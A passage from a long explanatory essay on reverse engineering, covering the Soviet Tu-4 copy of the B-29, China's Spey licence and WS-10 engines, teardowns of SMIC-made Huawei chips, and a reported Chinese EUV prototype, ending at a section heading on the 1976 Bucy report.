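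The engineers in Kazan could do very little of this work by measuring the B-29. A finished wing no longer has the jigs, or frames, that held its parts in position during assembly, and it doesn't show how many hours a riveter needs for a panel or which mistakes he is likely to make. Boeing had worked all this out in its own factories, and the Kazan engineers had to work it out again.

Both kinds of difficulty could occur in one component, such as the pressurised cabin. An engineer could measure the diameter and spacing of its rivets and analyse any sealant between the sheets, but he could not tell from a good seam how hard to squeeze each rivet, when to apply the sealant or how the factory had tested for leaks. Засыпкин and colleagues credit the programme with new processes, including airtight riveting.

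Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were also difficult to copy. Even after chemists had identified what a material was made of, factories had to change their usual methods to produce a suitable version. Several industries had to do this at once. For example, metal plants had to make new alloys, while electrical and chemical plants had to make thin wire with reliable insulation.

### From the first flight to a working bomber

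Whether the Tu-4 was on time depends on the deadline used. Smithsonian magazine says the first batch left the factory on schedule in 1947, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a deadline of two years. The order that Засыпкин and colleagues cite required the first aircraft to be ready for testing in June 1946, but it first flew on 19 May 1947, about a year late.

Western observers saw the result in August 1947, when three bombers flew over an air show near Moscow. They assumed that these were the three interned B-29s. Then a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version called the Tu-70, and they realised that the Soviets were building their own. The Tu-70 was itself partly American, because Tupolev's bureau had built it by joining a new fuselage to the wings and tail of the B-29 it had taken apart.

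The bombers at the show were far from ready for war. The first Tu-4 was essentially an experimental aircraft and lacked many pieces of equipment. The military did not accept one until 31 March 1948. At that point, 59 aircraft on the factory airfield had the right shape and very nearly the right weight but had not passed the military's acceptance tests. The factory delivered 17 by the end of that year and 120 in 1949. The type became fully operational only in mid-1949, four years after Stalin's order.

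Faults continued after the air force began using the copy. Propellers ran out of control, de-icing systems failed, and the landing gear was a chronic problem. On one flight an engine caught fire and the pilot, A. G. Vasil'chenko, told his crew to parachute out. Nine of the eleven people on board had jumped by the time the fire went out, and he landed safely. The B-29 had also been unreliable because the Americans had rushed it into combat, so the Soviet engineers were copying a design with unsolved problems.

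The usual figure for the number built is 847, but it may well be too low. Nuclear Companion, a website that summarises the dispute, attributes 847 to the historian Ivnamin Sultanov and an estimate of nearly 1,000 to Dmitriy Markov, who ran the project day to day. It also reproduces figures by year and factory from the Russian State Archive of the Economy, which add up to 1,296. Засыпкин and colleagues give 1,295 deliveries. The archival figures look stronger because they are so detailed. Hardesty's figure of 845 is for the size of the fleet around the time of the Korean War, and the running total in the archival figures passes that number during 1951, so the lower estimates may have started as a count taken before production ended.

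### Whether the Tu-4 proves that copying works

The Tu-4 shows that people can copy a very complicated artifact without its maker's cooperation. It is weaker evidence that they can do so from the artifact alone, because the Soviets had several other sources of knowledge.

The Soviets also had documents about the B-29. The interned bombers had several manuals on board, and the naval pilot who first flew *Ramp Tramp* for the Soviets used them to learn its controls. Tupolev's bureau later received these manuals and used them in its work on the copy, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website. An engineer can learn from flight and maintenance manuals what a valve is for and which parts need regular attention, but not how to manufacture a bomber. Soviet intelligence had also collected manuals, photographs and stolen technical material on the B-29 before any of the aircraft arrived.

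The copiers were also experienced aircraft designers. Tupolev had been designing a comparable bomber when Stalin stopped him, and Markov had worked on a Soviet adaptation of an American aircraft. Their engine designer could build on a family of licensed engines. In the terms of Curtis and colleagues, the barrier was very high, but the copiers had a great deal of skill and resources.

Few other copiers could have commanded those resources. Tupolev had each ministry appoint a senior official who answered to Beria for late or faulty parts. People worked 12 to 14 hours a day, and in the worst periods some had one day off a month. A private firm could not have ordered hundreds of factories to put a competitor's product first, and would have struggled to justify the cost. Later weapons may be harder to copy, even for a state.

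It is hard to say how much time the sample saved. Ingenium reports that the Soviet bomber command expected a domestically designed long-range bomber to enter service only in the early 1950s, which suggests a saving of perhaps two or three years. Tupolev's cancelled design was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, so it would have needed many of the same advances in electronics as the copy. Soviet industry still had to do that work to copy the B-29, but the engineers had a set of parts that they knew could work together, so they spent less time on designs that might have failed.

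Through the programme, Soviet factories also learned to make pressurised cabins for several people, turbocharged high-altitude engines, remote-controlled guns, bombing radar, and new alloys and synthetic materials. The copy would have been much easier if they had had all this process knowledge in 1945. They acquired much of it by trying to build the Tu-4 and checking their results against the American aircraft.

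By then the aircraft was becoming obsolete. Soviet factories were still building Tu-4s when American B-29 losses in the Korean War showed how vulnerable propeller-driven bombers were. In 1953 the Kazan plant switched to the Tu-16, a jet bomber designed by Tupolev's own bureau.

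## Jet engines in China, copied and licensed

The Soviet Union copied most of the B-29 but powered the copy with an engine from a family its factories had learned to build under licence. China later tried both copying and licensing with jet engines, and both efforts took decades. In 1975 it bought a licence to make the British Rolls-Royce Spey, and it also studied foreign engines while developing its own, the WS-10.

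These engines are turbofans. A fan at the front draws in air, and a compressor squeezes part of it into a chamber where fuel burns. The hot gas spins turbines that drive the fan and the compressor. Chandrashekar, Nagappa and Sundaresan (2011), in *Technology & Innovation in China*, explain that an engine is more efficient when the gas entering the turbine is hotter. Designers therefore run the gas hotter than the metal turbine blades could survive without cooling. The turbine's spin also pulls on each blade with a force of several tonnes.

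### What a turbine blade discloses

An engineer who saws open a turbine blade can map the passages that carry cooling air and the tiny holes that release it over the surface. The engineer can use chemical analysis to identify the composition of the superalloy, which is mostly nickel with a carefully chosen mixture of other elements. The engineer can also measure the layers of the coating with an electron microscope. There is typically a metal layer that resists corrosion and a ceramic layer that insulates.

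He can also see the crystal structure by etching the surface with acid. An ordinary casting solidifies as many small crystals, or grains, and tends to corrode and crack along the boundaries between them. A directionally solidified blade has long grains running from root to tip, so few boundaries lie across the direction of the pull. A single-crystal blade has no grain boundaries.

The casting conditions are harder to find. As the alloy freezes, it forms tiny branching structures called dendrites, and the distance between them gives some evidence of how it cooled. Metallurgists often use this approximation:

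*λ* = *K* / (*G*^(1/2) × *V*^(1/4))

Here *λ* is the spacing, *K* is a constant for the alloy, *G* is how steeply the temperature changes along the freezing metal, and *V* is how fast the solid grows. If one foundry uses half the *G* and four times the *V* of another, both get the same spacing, but the faster foundry is probably more likely to get unwanted grains and have to scrap the blade.

The alloy gets much of its strength from microscopic particles that form during heat treatment. Their size is evidence of the treatment, but several heating schedules can produce the same size. If the blade has been in service, the engine's heat will also have changed the particles. Measuring one good blade doesn't show how many bad ones the foundry threw away, or how long the maker ran test engines before trusting the design.

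### Casting a single crystal

Foundries use a version of lost-wax casting:

1. Workers make a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling passages and mould wax around it in the shape of the blade.
2. They dip the wax in ceramic slurry many times to build a shell, then melt the wax out. The core stays inside.
3. They stand the shell on a water-cooled copper plate in a vacuum furnace, heat it above the melting point of the alloy and pour in the metal.
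4. A machine slowly lowers the mould out of the hot zone, typically by a few millimetres a minute, so that the metal freezes from the bottom up.
5. Many crystals start to grow at the cold plate. They enter a narrow spiral passage, and only one comes out at the top. That crystal grows until it fills the blade.
6. Workers cut off the spiral and dissolve the core with a caustic solution.
7. They heat-treat the blade, drill its cooling holes, coat it and inspect it.

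The finished blade no longer has the spiral that made it a single crystal, so an engineer who had never heard of the method would have to invent it or read about it. Reading about it is easy today, because the basic technique has been in patents and journals for decades, but the engineer would still have to make it work thousands of times.

Casting and heat treatment can go wrong in several ways. If the core shifts by a fraction of a millimetre, one wall of the blade comes out too thin. A second crystal may start at a corner that cools too soon. The heat treatment has to be hot enough to dissolve the coarse particles left by casting, but a slightly higher temperature melts parts of the alloy. Rough handling beforehand can strain the metal so that new grains form in the furnace.

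Aakash's blog post *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* puts the yield, or the share of castings that pass, at 50 to 70 per cent for established makers and in the low tens for newcomers. Aakash is a commentator and gives no source for the figures, so they are only a rough guide. But a gap of that size is plausible, because small differences at each step multiply. If a blade has to survive ten steps, a foundry that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will get good blades from about 60 per cent of its castings. At 83 per cent per step, the yield falls to about 16 per cent.

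Manufacturers treat the hot end of the engine, which includes the turbine blades, differently from the rest. According to Chandrashekar and colleagues, the chairman of Rolls-Royce said the firm bought about 75 per cent of its components from outside suppliers but kept the hot end in-house.

### Why service life is hard to copy

A blade can pass every inspection and still wear out too early. Over hundreds of hours, heat and the pull from the engine's rotation stretch it slightly, and repeated starts and stops can crack it. To test whether a blade lasts 4,000 hours under normal conditions, a firm has to run it continuously for more than five months. It can shorten the test by making the blade hotter, but then it has to know how ageing at that temperature compares with ageing in service.

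The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. A firm relying on testing alone would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below 0.1 per cent (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). No firm could afford that many full-length engine tests. Established makers rely heavily on records of how their earlier engines wore out, but a newcomer has few such records.

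### The Spey licence

The licence should have spared China much of this work. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) reports that the deal the Xi'an Aero-Engine Company (XAE) signed in 1975 gave it the right to build the Spey. XAE also acquired sophisticated machine tools and new testing equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short-term training. In 1976 an American defence panel ranked licences with extensive teaching far above product sales as a way of passing on technology.

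XAE agreed to assemble only ten engines. It made the parts for four, and Rolls-Royce supplied the other six as kits. The Chinese side believed that it could take a few samples apart, examine them in detail and then copy the engine without help.

Rolls-Royce also sent experts to Xi'an, but XAE didn't let them into its production facilities. Instead, Chinese engineers visited them at their hotels to ask questions. The advisers were baffled, since they thought a factory had to build engines in series to master the technology. The arrangement was also a poor way to pass on tacit knowledge, because an adviser in a hotel can't notice that somebody in the workshop is clamping a part badly and can only answer the questions his visitors think to ask.

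XAE struggled for years. In 1980 the Chinese proposed developing a new version of the Spey with Rolls-Royce, which refused because it saw no commercial future in upgrading an obsolete design. XAE and Rolls-Royce worked together more closely from 1996, when they set up a joint factory for components such as low-pressure turbine blades for civil aircraft. In 2001 Rolls-Royce sold China another 90 reconditioned Speys for the JH-7 combat aircraft and reportedly agreed to license production again. China certified its own version, the WS-9 Qinling, in 2003 and began series production in the late 2000s.

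*Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, gives different dates. It places the sale in 1976 and the first home-grown engines from the production line in 2013, although the wait was expected to be about ten years. The 2013 date may refer to an engine with fewer imported parts. In both accounts, the work took about three decades or more.

This is evidence that written instructions, machines and short courses are not always enough, but the Spey was not a clean test. A factory that builds ten engines gets very little practice, and XAE could have chosen to build more. Cheung and colleagues suggest that the engine industry failed perhaps mainly because it lacked support from the country's leaders, who gave priority to nuclear weapons, missiles and space. The Cultural Revolution had also disrupted the industry, and money was short. China spent 150 million yuan over 20 years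 on one earlier engine, the WP-6, about 5 per cent of the cost of a comparable Western programme.

XAE also had too few experienced people. Soviet factories trained Chinese engineers in the 1950s, but the training stopped when the two countries fell out in 1960. Cheung and colleagues say XAE therefore lacked absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise outside knowledge, take it in and use it. By this account, the licence may well have contained most of what an experienced engine maker would have needed, but XAE could not yet use it.

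### The WS-10

According to Chandrashekar and colleagues, China had trouble reverse engineering Soviet aircraft and had begun a major overhaul of its engine research by 1980. The overhaul led to the WS-10 engine by 1992, but flight tests were delayed for about a decade and the engine qualified only in 2005.

Holderness and colleagues instead say that China based the WS-10 on technology reverse-engineered from the Russian Su-27 fighter. Russia had sold China whole assembly lines and a licence to build the airframe, and Russian specialists advised inside Chinese factories. But a version of the WS-10 already existed when Russia and China signed their cooperation agreement in 1992. Both accounts could be right if Chinese engineers reworked their design after studying the Su-27's engine.

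China certified the licensed Spey only two years before it qualified the WS-10, which it had developed with the help of foreign examples. The comparison slightly understates what the licence achieved, because engineers learned things from the Spey that they could use in other projects. The WS-10 was also a newer type of engine, and its developers didn't have to match every part of an original.

The engine that qualified in 2005 had directionally solidified blades. Pratt & Whitney, the American firm that pioneered both directionally solidified and single-crystal blades, had brought each into service within six or seven years of inventing it. Most other leading engine makers had caught up by about 1985. Chinese institutes had been working on single crystals since the early 1980s, and American experts judged that China was able to make single-crystal blades during the WS-10's development.

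Chandrashekar and colleagues blame the way China made decisions. The air force was the only customer, and it had to weigh a risky new technology against its immediate need for aircraft. Imports created groups with an interest in continuing to import. The researchers also found that the three main Chinese institutes publishing on single crystals had no joint papers, and that only two of the 19 organisations in the network were companies. In the United States, engine companies did much of the research.

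That explanation may be right, but low yield would also fit the evidence. Research papers describe the blades a laboratory managed to make and usually leave out how many attempts failed. A directionally solidified blade is allowed to have several grains, so a foundry can keep some castings that it would have to scrap if they were meant to be single crystals. If Chinese foundries were still scrapping most of their single-crystal blades, the older, directionally solidified kind would have been a sensible choice.

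### Whether complexity has made copying harder

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying advanced weapons has become much harder since the late nineteenth century. Scholars of international relations had often assumed that latecomers have an advantage, because they can use the leaders' research without paying for it and avoid the leaders' mistakes. Gilli and Gilli think latecomers have this advantage only if they can acquire the necessary industry fairly easily and the innovator's know-how spreads quickly.

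They think both conditions held before the First World War. Germany soon matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships. Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships faster and larger than their British counterparts. But China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite the internet, global trade and extensive cyber espionage.

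Their explanation is that weapons now have more components, each more sophisticated, and must work in harsher conditions. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. If any two components could interfere with each other, an aircraft with 300 components would have about 45,000 pairs to check, and one with 300,000 would have about 45 billion.

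Most components never affect each other, though, and engineers divide an aircraft into sections partly to limit such checks. The B-29 also had about 105,000 parts, according to Hardesty, a third of the figure for the 2010s, and the Soviets still copied it as the Tu-4 within a few years. The two counts may define a component differently, but if they are roughly comparable, the number of components can't explain much of the difference between the Tu-4 and China's engines.

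The argument about precision seems stronger. Gilli and Gilli note that a 0.1 mm variation in the gap between a rotating engine part and its surroundings can significantly affect the system. They also argue that more of the knowledge needed to build such machines is tacit or spread across an organisation so that no single employee has it. Stolen drawings contain little of this knowledge.

Theft cases give that claim some support. A US court convicted Xiaoqing Zheng in 2022 of conspiring to steal turbine secrets from GE, and Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun targeted experts at Western aerospace firms. Holderness and colleagues report that China had not managed to make its engine industry self-sufficient using stolen information. Xu also tried to get the experts to speak to Chinese engineers, which suggests his side knew that documents weren't enough.

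Robert Farley, another political scientist, raised two objections. In one, he asked whether the German success depended on the kind of innovation, since a big-gun battleship might have been easier to copy than other inventions of its time. Gilli and Gilli agreed in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that some innovations are harder to copy than others, but thought the growth in complexity over 150 years outweighed these differences. With only two main cases, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

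Farley also objects, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, export controls and intellectual property law. These factors matter a lot for engines. Western governments restricted arms sales to China after 1989, so some of the delay may be due to policy rather than complexity. Because China could buy good engines from Russia, it also had less reason to take risks on its own engines.

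Michael Horowitz had taken almost the opposite view to Gilli and Gilli, warning that military technology might become increasingly "lootable" as it came to share more with commercial products. He later responded to their article in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers*. His warning seems to fit some electronics and software better than turbine blades. Airliner engines use similar blades, so the technology is commercial as well as military, but very few firms can make them.

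The spread of single-crystal blades suggests that experience matters as much as complexity. General Electric started behind Pratt & Whitney but overtook it within about ten years. The blades were equally complex for General Electric and XAE, but General Electric already knew how to build engines.

### Chinese engines in 2025 and 2026

According to a forecast in Andrew Erickson (2011), China would be able to consistently mass-produce top-quality engines for a fifth-generation fighter, the most advanced type, in about five to ten years, or between 2016 and 2021. China showed its J-20 stealth fighter with domestic engines in public in 2021, according to Global Times' *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth fighters*. Those engines were versions of the WS-10, not the more powerful WS-15 that China intended for the J-20. Work on the WS-15 began in the late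 1990s, and it first flew on a J-20 in 2022.

FlightGlobal reported that by September 2025 the WS-10 was in widespread front-line service and China had a large domestic engine, the WS-20, on a tanker aircraft. In late 2026 photographs showed a J-15T carrier fighter with two WS-10s in place of its usual Russian engines. Carrier use is demanding because the engines have to withstand catapult launches and salty air. UA.News' *China reportedly fits J-15T fighters with domestic WS-10 engines* adds that newer versions of the J-10, J-16, J-20 and J-35 had already switched to Chinese engines.

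The WS-15 has reportedly entered series production too. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* (2026) gives it a thrust of 180 to 185 kilonewtons, compared with 156 for the F-22's engine and 191 for the F-35's. China has not published enough for outsiders to check this.

Durability has improved more slowly. Holderness and colleagues wrote that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones. In September 2025 Steve Russell, who runs advanced projects at GE Aerospace, said that Chinese engines were "catching up" but needed an overhaul after hundreds of hours, compared with thousands for American ones. GE wants the US government to fund new engines, so Russell has a reason to describe China as a fast-approaching rival. He has less obvious reason to exaggerate China's weaknesses, though he may want to advertise GE's products.

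An air force can use an engine even if it has a short life. Suppose it flies 300 twin-engined fighters for 200 hours a year each, or 120,000 engine hours. If an engine lasts 4,000 hours, the air force wears out 30 a year. If it lasts 1,000 hours, the air force wears out 120, which is expensive but possible for a country with large factories. With the shorter-lived engine, the air force also needs more mechanics and has more aircraft out of action at any time.

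Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, doubts that heavy reliance on imports and reverse engineering helped China's progress much. He credits a national engine plan that became a priority in 2016, the merger of scattered manufacturers into one state company that year, and more independent research. Holderness and colleagues report that Chinese factories still depended on imported machine tools to make engine parts, from countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy, because Chinese firms couldn't build the most complex ones.

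Gilli and Gilli predicted that China would not easily copy American weapons or erode American superiority any time soon. They seem to have been mostly right about copying, since China's jet engines took decades of work and still appear to wear out much sooner than American ones. Seven years later, their prediction about superiority looks weaker, because China now flies stealth fighters on its own engines. It developed those engines partly by acquiring the experience that Gilli and Gilli said it lacked.

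## Chips and the machines that make them

A Huawei phone's processor is much easier to get than a fighter engine, because anyone can buy the phone and take the processor out. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs the processor, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes it. Huawei could use TSMC's factories in Taiwan until American export controls cut it off in late 2020. Export controls also stop SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC says little in public about its processes, so much of the evidence about them comes from laboratories that cut the chips open.

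### How a laboratory takes a chip apart

A chip is a thin piece of silicon, called a die, with billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on its surface and layers of metal wiring above them. Analysts first dissolve or grind away the package around the die. A photograph of the bare die shows its main blocks, such as processor cores and memory.

To see a chip's wiring, analysts polish or etch away one layer at a time and photograph each new surface before they destroy it. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* mentions analysts grinding down a Kirin 9030, a Huawei processor from 2025. The finest details are much smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so photographing them takes an electron microscope. The surface has to stay extremely flat, or one corner of the picture will show a different layer from the rest. Software joins the pictures and lines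 up the layers so that an engineer can follow a wire from one transistor to the next.

For a side view, analysts cut out a very thin slice and pass electrons through it. They can also identify the elements in the slice from the X-rays it gives off. Even specialists can misread these slices. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, describe a teardown of the Kirin 9030 Pro by their research firm, SemiAnalysis. The team thought it had cut into the graphics processor, but the transistor pattern it found made no sense there. X-ray analysis showed that the team had cut into the memory beside it.

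A laboratory can also measure the electrical behaviour of single transistors, as in TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis*.

In the United States, the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects a chip's layout for ten years, but it allows people to copy the layout to analyse it, and to use what they learn in an original layout of their own. The Act doesn't protect the manufacturing process, so the owner has to rely on patents or secrecy for that.

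### Identifying the process

In September 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor called the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that sells chip analyses, needed about a day to work out where it came from. The die measured 107 square millimetres, only 2 per cent more than an earlier Kirin that TSMC had made, so its size revealed very little. But features on the die pointed to SMIC. The spacing of the transistors and the lowest wires matched a 7-nanometre process, which SMIC calls N+2. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and "7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of processes, not the size of any particular part.)

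Teardowns are good at identifying the process used to make a chip. In 2025, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that the laptop's chip was again made with N+2, not the new 5-nanometre process people had speculated about. Six months later, the firm found a newer process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) places it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

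Ahmad and Wagner compared N+3 with TSMC's N6, using a cheap phone chip made by TSMC. In this table, the gate is the part that switches a transistor on and off, and a standard cell is the basic building block of a circuit. The 63 and 40 nm figures for N+2 follow from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from one gate to the next | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
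| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Distance from one wire to the next in the finest layer | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |

Tom's Hardware had earlier inferred from TechInsights' wording that the transistor dimensions had hardly changed since N+2, but these measurements showed that the gates were almost 10 per cent closer together.

A single measurement can also make a process look better than it is. The spacing of SMIC's finest wires is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's far more advanced Panther Lake chips. But these wires only make connections within a cell, and Ahmad and Wagner warn that the tighter spacing doesn't make SMIC's process better than Intel's.

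Transistor density figures also depend on how they are calculated. Ahmad and Wagner calculate 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 from the sizes of two common circuits. Huawei's own figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro is about 155 million, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. Huawei's method may give more weight to memory, which packs transistors tightly.

### Working out how SMIC printed the wires

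A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which can print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a much shorter wavelength and can print finer lines.

A spacing of 32.5 nm is too fine for a single DUV exposure. Ahmad and Wagner therefore think SMIC printed coarser lines and multiplied them, roughly like this:

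1. The machine prints ridges 130 nm apart.
2. The factory coats the ridges with a thin film, then etches the film so that it remains only on their sides.
3. It removes the ridges. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, so the walls are 65 nm apart.
4. It uses the walls as new ridges and repeats the trick, which brings the spacing down to 32.5 nm.

The finished chip contains none of the ridges, but the method is slightly uneven, so the wire widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm. Ahmad and Wagner treat this alternation as a trace of the two rounds.

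The fins, thin upright strips of silicon that carry current through the transistors, were harder to work out. In the processor cores, the gaps between pairs of fins alternated between 78 and 88 nm. SMIC could have produced this by printing ridges at two different spacings, though that would be unusual. The team then looked at the memory it had cut into by mistake, where the fins form a different pattern. Both patterns fit a single grid, made by printing ridges 128 nm apart and turning each ridge into four. The cores alone were compatible with at least two processes, and the memory, made by the same process as the cores, helped the team choose between them.

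The slices did not show what kind of light the factory used. TSMC uses EUV in N6, but Ahmad and Wagner could not tell from the images which layers it printed that way. So the belief that SMIC made N+3 without EUV is based partly on evidence from outside the chip. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the EUV machines on the market, says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

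TechInsights says its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* goes further and reconstructs the process flow for N+3, including the complete set of masks. This would be very useful to a competitor, but it is a sequence that could have produced the chip, and SMIC's own may differ in places. A chip like this goes through several hundred steps, many of them cleaning, heating or inspection. An analyst can see that the factory etched a trench, but generally can't see the gas pressure in the chamber, how long the silicon waited before the next step, or which measurement would have made an operator stop the line.

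He also cannot tell from the chip what it cost to make. Multiplying lines takes extra masks and steps, so N+3 is probably more expensive than a process that prints the same lines in one exposure. How much more depends on SMIC's wages, equipment, any subsidies and, above all, yield.

### Estimating yield from a chip that works

Factories make many dies at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and as with turbine blades, the cost of a good one depends heavily on the yield. If harmful defects land on the wafer at random, a simple model gives the yield as:

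*Y* = *e*^(−*AD*)

Here *A* is the area of the die, *D* is the average number of harmful defects per unit of area, and *e* is about 2.718. The Kirin 9030 Pro has an area of about 1.4 square centimetres. A large AI chip may have a die of about 8. Three possible defect rates give very different results:

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of the phone chip | Yield of the AI chip |
|---|---|---|
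| 0.1 | 87% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.03% |

A phone from a shop would contain the same working chip in all three cases, so analysts have to look for indirect clues, which can support opposite conclusions. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC's fins were taller and narrower than TSMC's, with a height about 9.5 times their width compared with 7.8. This could be evidence of good control, since tall, narrow fins give the gate a firmer grip on the current. But such fins could also be fragile, and SMIC may be breaking a lot of them. The measurements also came from only a handful of cuts, very few for a chip with billions of transistors.

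TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because the wires were so close together. In the later *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights accepted that SMIC could make a production-quality phone chip but still expected low yields for much larger AI chips. Both judgements could be right, because the same defect rate spoils a larger share of large dies than of small ones. But the table probably makes large chips look worse than they are, because an AI chip contains many identical units, and its maker can switch off a few faulty ones and still sell the chip.

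### The Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei released its newest processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open. The chip contains two stacked dies with their copper wiring bonded directly together. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 vertical connections through the lower die, and the space around them takes up about 8 per cent of that die's usable area.

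Huawei calls the design LogicFolding. In June, before the chip came out, Ahmad and Wagner described it as splitting the same piece of logic between several dies. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, points out that the lower die in the actual chip is mostly cache (fast memory) and input and output circuits. Huawei seems to have stacked less logic than the name suggests. A teardown is well suited to checking a claim like this because the claim is about the product's layout.

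Analysts think SMIC made the upper die with N+3 and the lower one with the older N+2, but neither company has confirmed it.

IT之家 reports that the die photographs show a die measuring 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 121 square millimetres, compared with about 140 for the Kirin 9030 Pro. A smaller die should have a higher yield. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, for example, the yield would rise from 50 to 55 per cent. But Huawei puts the chip only in its most expensive phones, which may mean that SMIC can't make many good ones.

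The bonding method is also unknown, and it affects the yield. If the factory tests the dies first and bonds only the good ones, it loses few extra dies. If it bonds whole wafers, it can't choose which dies to pair, and a chip works only if both of its dies do. With the same defect rate in each, the yield would be about 30 per cent (0.55 × 0.55) even if the bonding never failed. The two dies are exactly the same size, as bonding whole wafers would require, but Huawei could have chosen equal sizes for another reason. A finished chip has two good dies with either method.

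Huawei says its new smartphone chip contains no American components. According to Amir (2026), in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*, SMIC still makes the chip with ASML's DUV machines and American tools bought before October 2022. Both statements can be true, because the machines that make a chip are not among its components. China would need its own machines to make such chips independently.

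### A Chinese EUV machine

In an EUV machine, lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into a plasma at about 200,000 °C that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors focus the light onto the wafer, because glass lenses would absorb it. ASML's most advanced machines weigh 180 tonnes, and an EUV machine costs around $250 million.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine earlier that year. The report relies mainly on two unnamed sources who knew the project, and the Chinese government did not comment. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The team failed to match the size of ASML's machine, so it built one many times larger to get more power, and the prototype takes up most of a factory floor.

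The project's team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. It also used restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. A salvaged part can help a prototype work even if nobody in China knows how to make another.

The project also uses components as samples. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and reassemble them, with a camera filming each desk and a bonus for those who succeed. The recordings preserve the order of disassembly, which is easy to lose. Someone who can reassemble a component has learned how its pieces fit together, but not how the supplier made them.

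The mirrors show how large that gap can be. An EUV mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. A laboratory could slice a mirror and measure those layers much as it measures a chip. To make one, a factory has to deposit the layers evenly over a curved surface that is smooth almost to the width of an atom, and needs instruments good enough to detect its errors. The German company Zeiss, which supplies ASML, says its mirrors take months to produce. Reuters' sources say the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the team couldn't get optics of that quality.

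The other source of knowledge was the team's former ASML engineers, many of them recently retired, who worked under false names. A wider Chinese recruitment drive offered semiconductor experts signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, joined a state institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

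Reuters' sources said that reverse engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. This is plausible and fits a 1976 American defence panel's view that manufacturing know-how is central to semiconductors. It would also help explain why the prototype produces light but has poor optics, since Reuters names an ASML light-source expert among China's recruits and mentions nobody from Zeiss. But the mirrors may just be harder to make. Nobody outside the project can say how far it would have got with the parts alone.

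Even with the veterans, copying ASML is not the only option. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports that two teams are developing their own EUV light sources. All of the teams know that a commercial EUV machine is possible, which ASML didn't know when it started. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that this gives China an advantage.

The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019. To meet the 2030 date, the Chinese team would have to go from a prototype to working chips in about five years, and it would still have to make the machine reliable enough for a factory after that.

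## The Bucy report of 1976 and the control of know-how

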